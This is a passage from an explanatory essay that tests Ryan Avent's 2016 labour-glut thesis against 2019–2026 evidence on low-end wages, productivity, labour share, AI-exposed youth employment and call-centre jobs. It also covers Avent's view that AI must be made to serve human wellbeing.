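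An elite belief could plausibly spread that way, but the claim needs evidence that elites changed first and others followed. Jonathan Rauch, who reviewed the book in The UnPopulist's *Liberal Societies Need Grand Stories About Themselves* (2026), complained that it ignores "vast troves of polling, reporting, and scholarship". Whether the belief spread this way also matters for the remedy. If Lindsey is right that people have simply come to need each other less, a better story about society might do little to restore the old habits.

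Avent has no such story to offer yet. Rauch found this anticlimactic but was also relieved that the book contained no grand and horrible new ideas. He would look first to the schools, churches, media companies and political leaders that he thinks have failed to do their jobs.

Avent's answer has changed substantially since 2016. In *And we're back* (2026), the newsletter post that announced the book, he described the crisis of liberal democracy as "not a crisis of material desperation". He blamed the isolation of large parts of the population, made worse by "the cynicism and moral apathy of a very broad class of elites". He also doubted that political reform or "a bit of economic redistribution" would be enough. He had once hoped that people would be free to find their own enjoyment, but he told Lindsey that the idea of living to satisfy our preferences "just doesn't do it".

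He supports this diagnosis by comparing the present with the early 20th century, when people were far poorer. The comparison shows that hunger isn't driving the current crisis, but his earlier explanation was about workers losing bargaining power and standing while the economy grows, which can happen even in a rich country. The two explanations are compatible, and Avent has not shown that the newer one explains more of the crisis.

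Avent told The Overhead Wire that governments still need to reform how they approve infrastructure. But he expected opponents to keep finding obstacles until people came to feel that it was wrong to use endless lawsuits to block a project that would greatly improve other people's lives.

### What AI is for

In the final chapters of *In Good Faith*, Avent treats AI partly as a rival faith. He writes, in a passage quoted in The Gospel Coalition's review, that online forums about AI contain material "of what can only be described as a theological nature". According to the review, he also insists that people remain responsible for the systems they create and for the results.

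He made the point more informally on the podcast, where he said some people in Silicon Valley "very nearly worship technology" and pursue AI with an almost messianic fervour, hoping to overcome death and settle the galaxy. He found parts of this attractive, but he wanted a story centred on human wellbeing and what makes us human, including the arts and the things people make for each other. He did not think settling Neptune would appeal to most people.

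Avent added that this "incredibly powerful new technology" must be "made to serve us", and that people shouldn't let it take over their lives for the sake of comfort. He described this as a duty, along with improving a local school and holding American democracy together.

He doesn't appear to have published a view on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm or on how governments should regulate AI. The one post about robots from the early months of his newsletter, *Ok Computer*, deals with jobs, and the 2026 announcement of the book doesn't mention AI. On the podcast, he didn't explain who would make AI serve people, or how. He said only that he had faith in gradual reform, which over 200 years had made cities livable and given workers basic rights, but didn't know whether it would be enough now.

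## Has the labour glut he described appeared?

If Avent was right in 2016, pay for the lowest earners should have stayed weak even when nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Productivity should have grown slowly for as long as labour was cheap. The labour share should have kept falling, with a skilled minority taking most of the gains. He expected bad jobs more than mass unemployment, so low unemployment isn't by itself evidence against his view.

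### Pay at the bottom

The American unemployment rate fell from just under 5% when the book came out to 3.5% by the end of 2019. Sceptics asked how machines could be displacing workers when unemployment was so low and productivity was growing slowly. Avent replied in *Ok Computer* that firms may leave labour-saving machines unused for reasons unrelated to what the machines can do. An employer with bargaining power over its workers and few competitors has little need to cut costs, and weak demand gives it little reason to expand. Automation could then be "a very real threat worth preparing for" even if it was doing little damage yet.

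This point about timing is reasonable, but it leaves the argument as hard to test as it was in the dispute with Baker. Pay is a better test, since a glut should hold wages down whatever the unemployment rate.

The rise in low pay after the pandemic did not fit Avent's argument. Unemployment fell to 3.4% in early 2023, the lowest for more than half a century, and employers had to compete for staff. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), the economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that pay grew much faster at the bottom than at the top, reversing roughly a third of the growth since 1980 in the gap between high and low earners. Young workers without degrees were especially likely to change jobs, and the pay advantage of graduates shrank, so the gains weren't going mainly to a skilled few.

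If people can raise their pay by quitting, there is no glut of labour. The circumstances were unusual, since the pandemic had taken people out of the workforce while governments kept households spending. Even so, the episode supports Baker's view that weak demand had been holding wages back. Once spending was high enough, employers ran short of cheap labour within a couple of years, which is hard to reconcile with a large and lasting surplus of workers.

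### Productivity and the labour share

American productivity is growing faster than it was when Avent wrote. It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about twice the average rate that Baker reported for 2006 to 2016, but still below the almost 3% of the decade from 1995. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported.

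Avent's theory can explain the improvement in productivity. If cheap labour discourages firms from buying machines, more expensive labour should encourage them, and a few years of rising pay at the bottom could have had that effect. But new technology or an ordinary upswing could also have raised productivity, so the national figure doesn't favour his account over the others. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter, so the gains must have come from elsewhere in the economy, and factory robots are unlikely to explain them. Quarterly figures are volatile, however, so a single one is weak evidence.

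Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use official data in which the labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Most of those years came before Avent's book, so he was trying to explain the fall more than predict it.

The latest productivity release suggests that the labour share fell in the third quarter of 2026. Unit labour costs, the amount businesses pay workers for each unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. The labour share is unit labour costs divided by the price of output, so it fell unless businesses' prices dropped at least as fast. Hourly pay still rose, at an annual rate of about 2.9% before inflation, because output per hour grew faster than unit labour costs fell.

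Pay can also rise over longer periods while the labour share falls. If output per worker grows by 30% while the labour share drops from 67.8% to 58.4%, average pay still rises by about 12%, because workers receive a smaller share of a much larger total. Autor and Kausik also argue that wages peak at a certain labour share, which depends on how much capital an economy has per worker. Above that level, more automation raises wages while reducing workers' share of output. They used data from the United States and eleven other industrialised countries.

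The proof assumes a competitive economy, whereas Avent was worried about employers having more bargaining power than workers, so it can't rule out his explanation. But it means that a falling labour share is weak evidence of a glut unless pay is also falling or stagnant.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best evidence that machines are now closing off jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to generative AI. By September 2025, employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment among experienced workers had held steady.

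The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* follows millions of workers through June 2026. It puts employment of young workers in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. The 16% and 19% were calculated differently, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the gap grew, but Brynjolfsson and his colleagues report that it has widened steadily.

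A 19% gap also does not mean that 19% of jobs were lost, because it is measured relative to less-exposed occupations. If employment in both groups had started at 100 and the less-exposed occupations had grown to 110, the exposed ones would be at about 89. If the less-exposed occupations had grown to 125, the exposed ones would be at about 101, with no net loss of jobs.

The gap has grown mostly because employers have hired fewer young people, with little increase in departures. The declines are largest where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker. Where AI mainly helps workers do their jobs, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. That resembles Avent's prediction that skilled people would gain while others fared worse, although the split here is more by age and experience than by education.

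Several findings make the cause less certain. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues account for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. It remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. They call their results early, descriptive indicators and don't present them as estimates of what AI caused.

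They also found no sign of widespread job losses, and other researchers agree. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article, that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment at other firms. In *AI and the Job Market*, Lorica (2026) concludes from the broader evidence that AI is changing work faster than it is changing employment.

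Radiology is an example of how that can happen. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better than people. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* notes that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and sign the reports. Avent had allowed for jobs to change in this way. Radiologists have kept their pay and their work, but radiology doesn't have enough posts to absorb millions of displaced workers, so the case doesn't refute his employment trilemma.

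Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026 to look for the young people whom employers hadn't hired. Unemployment among recent graduates hadn't jumped compared with earlier summers, nor had it risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped looking but said they wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no statistically significant increase in 2026.

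This and the payroll data could both be right if many of the young people shut out of exposed occupations found other work. Avent would expect that, and would expect the other work to pay less. But neither study follows individuals to compare the job they took with the one they would otherwise have had. The payroll study did find that firms were adjusting through employment and hardly at all through base pay, whereas Avent expected much of the adjustment to come through wages. Pay in the exposed occupations can't settle whether he is right, because he expected the pressure to show up in the jobs that displaced people turn to next.

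### What happened in call centres

Call centres come closer to a direct test, because researchers have traced where their workers go. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs estimated that the number of people working in call centres worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

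The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative work. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, call-centre employment there stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump would have hit both, so something specific to call centres must have changed, and AI is an obvious candidate. The chief executive of TaskUs, a large call-centre operator, thinks AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%.

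Better jobs exist in these middle-income countries, but few former call-centre workers get them. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where their median pay rises by 7 to 13%. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

This closely resembles the movement of workers into less skilled jobs that Avent described. Most of the people who lose ground are still working, like the third greeter at Walmart. The pattern also casts doubt on the expectation that growth in better-paid work will automatically take care of displaced workers.

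Revelio Labs measured only what happened to the workers who moved. Its figures don't show whether they pushed down pay for everyone already doing those jobs, which is the next step in Avent's argument. People who leave a job often earn less in the next one because their experience is worth less there, and this can happen even without a surplus of workers. Some of those who moved may also have left by choice. Showing Avent's glut would require evidence that sales and office pay grew more slowly in the places where more former call-centre workers arrived.

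The Philippines, one of the world's main suppliers of call-centre work, has by contrast gained jobs. Its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry association figures cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The wider outsourcing industry has lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but even the lower figure implies growth of roughly 4% a year. J.C. Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the article, thinks the cut was partly a correction of ambitious expectations.

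Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total covers other outsourced office work as well as calls, and one country can gain while the world total falls. AI may even be helping the Philippines. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that an early translation tool on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested that something similar may now be happening with labour, which firms can trade across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle.

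If she is right, AI is adding to the supply of labour both by doing some of the work itself and by making workers in Manila better substitutes for workers in Ohio. The second effect also raises demand for Filipino workers, so hiring can boom in one country while another has a glut of labour.

AI can also make workers more valuable to their employers. The Straits Times describes research from 2025 in which AI assistance helped customer-support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. The least experienced benefited most, which counts against the idea that technology mainly rewards the best performers. But if the number of issues stays the same, a firm whose staff each resolve 15% more needs about 13% fewer of them. Better tools can therefore improve the work of those who keep their jobs while leading the firm to stop hiring.

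### Would workers gain if the machines were much better?

In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that workers should hope for machines that far outperform them. When a machine does a task extremely cheaply, the result becomes almost free, so people spend their money on the tasks machines still can't do, which Jones calls bottlenecks. Thanks to combine harvesters, corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm gate, but a pound of corn chips may cost $4 because people still have to transport, process and sell the corn.

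An example shows why the margin matters. Suppose 100 workers make only tables. Each table takes one day's work to build and another to deliver, so they produce 50 tables a day, and a day's wage buys half a table. Then someone invents a machine that can build tables but not deliver them. All 100 workers switch to deliveries, and output doubles.

| | No machine | Machine costs 90% of a day's wage per table | Machine costs 1% of a day's wage per table |
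|---|---|---|---|
| Tables made per day | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Tables a day's wage buys | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Workers' share of income | 100% | 53% | 99% |

With the expensive machine, workers go through the upheaval of changing jobs for a tiny rise in pay, and the machine's owners take nearly half of the income. With the cheap one, workers' pay almost doubles. Jones accepts that machines only slightly better than people could leave workers worse off, but he expects AI to be far cheaper than people wherever it can do a task, because computers are fast and electricity costs less than wages.

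The example assumes that all the builders can deliver tables and that customers want twice as many. Avent would question both assumptions. If customers want only 60 tables, 60 people can deliver them and the other 40 must compete for those jobs or find other work. Wages then depend on whether people spend what they save on other work that the 40 can do, and on how well that work pays.

Jones and Avent agree that people will move to the work that machines can't do, but they disagree about how well it will pay. In Avent's example of solar panels, the equipment is cheap, so labour makes up most of the bill. Jones would expect the value to go to the installers because they are the bottleneck, while Avent expected customers to resist paying them more. If many displaced workers can learn the job, competition between them will limit installers' pay, however large labour's share of the bill. Installers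 will do well if few people can do the work, or if demand grows so much that employers run out of recruits.

History partly supports both Jones and Avent. Farming employed 80 to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% now, while real income per worker has risen about 25-fold. Jones's other example, computing, is weaker. He observes that business investment in computers and software peaks at around 4% of GDP even though computers are everywhere, so their makers haven't taken over the economy. But the spread of computers coincided with the decades of stagnant pay and falling labour share that troubled Avent. Computers became extremely cheap, yet typical workers didn't get the kind of gains that the table example implies.

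The call-centre figures also fall short of Jones's happy case. A cut of 25 to 50% in the cost of customer support is much smaller than the cut the combine harvester made in the cost of harvesting corn. Households also buy little customer support directly, so a former call-centre worker won't recover much of a pay cut through lower prices. That could change if AI makes similar cuts in the cost of many larger parts of the household budget.

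Jones also moves closer to Avent by conceding that displaced workers need somewhere to go and that sudden change can overwhelm them. In 1830, English farm labourers rioted after threshing machines took away their winter work, but there were few riots where other jobs were plentiful. If machines could eventually do everything, their owners would receive nearly all the income and governments would have to decide how to share it, though Jones thinks that day is far off.

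### "A little before its time"

Avent has never said that the full glut has arrived. In *Ok Computer*, he wrote that the almost unlimited supply of labour he expected was "not where we are now". He claimed only that the data were "at least somewhat consistent" with his account. He also pointed out that economists had been too confident before, when most dismissed the idea that trade could do workers lasting harm.

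He mainly regretted how he had presented the book. He had wanted to stand apart from both the people who thought robots were taking the jobs and those who were sure they weren't, but "it didn't work". He had used robots to interest publishers and readers. Given another chance, he would have written about abundance and how institutions designed for scarce labour go wrong when labour becomes plentiful.

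He had also come to understand why some economists thought the subject a distraction. A writer has limited space, and it makes sense to write about weak demand if that is the more urgent problem and the easier one to fix. Wages for low-paid workers rose a few years later, which suggests that those economists had their priorities right for the time.

In 2026, Avent told The Overhead Wire that the book had been "a little before its time". That is a fair assessment of his argument about jobs, since employers were by then hiring fewer young people for the work that AI does best. But it is too generous an assessment of his forecast about pay, because pay rose faster for the lowest-paid Americans than for everyone else in the early 2020s.
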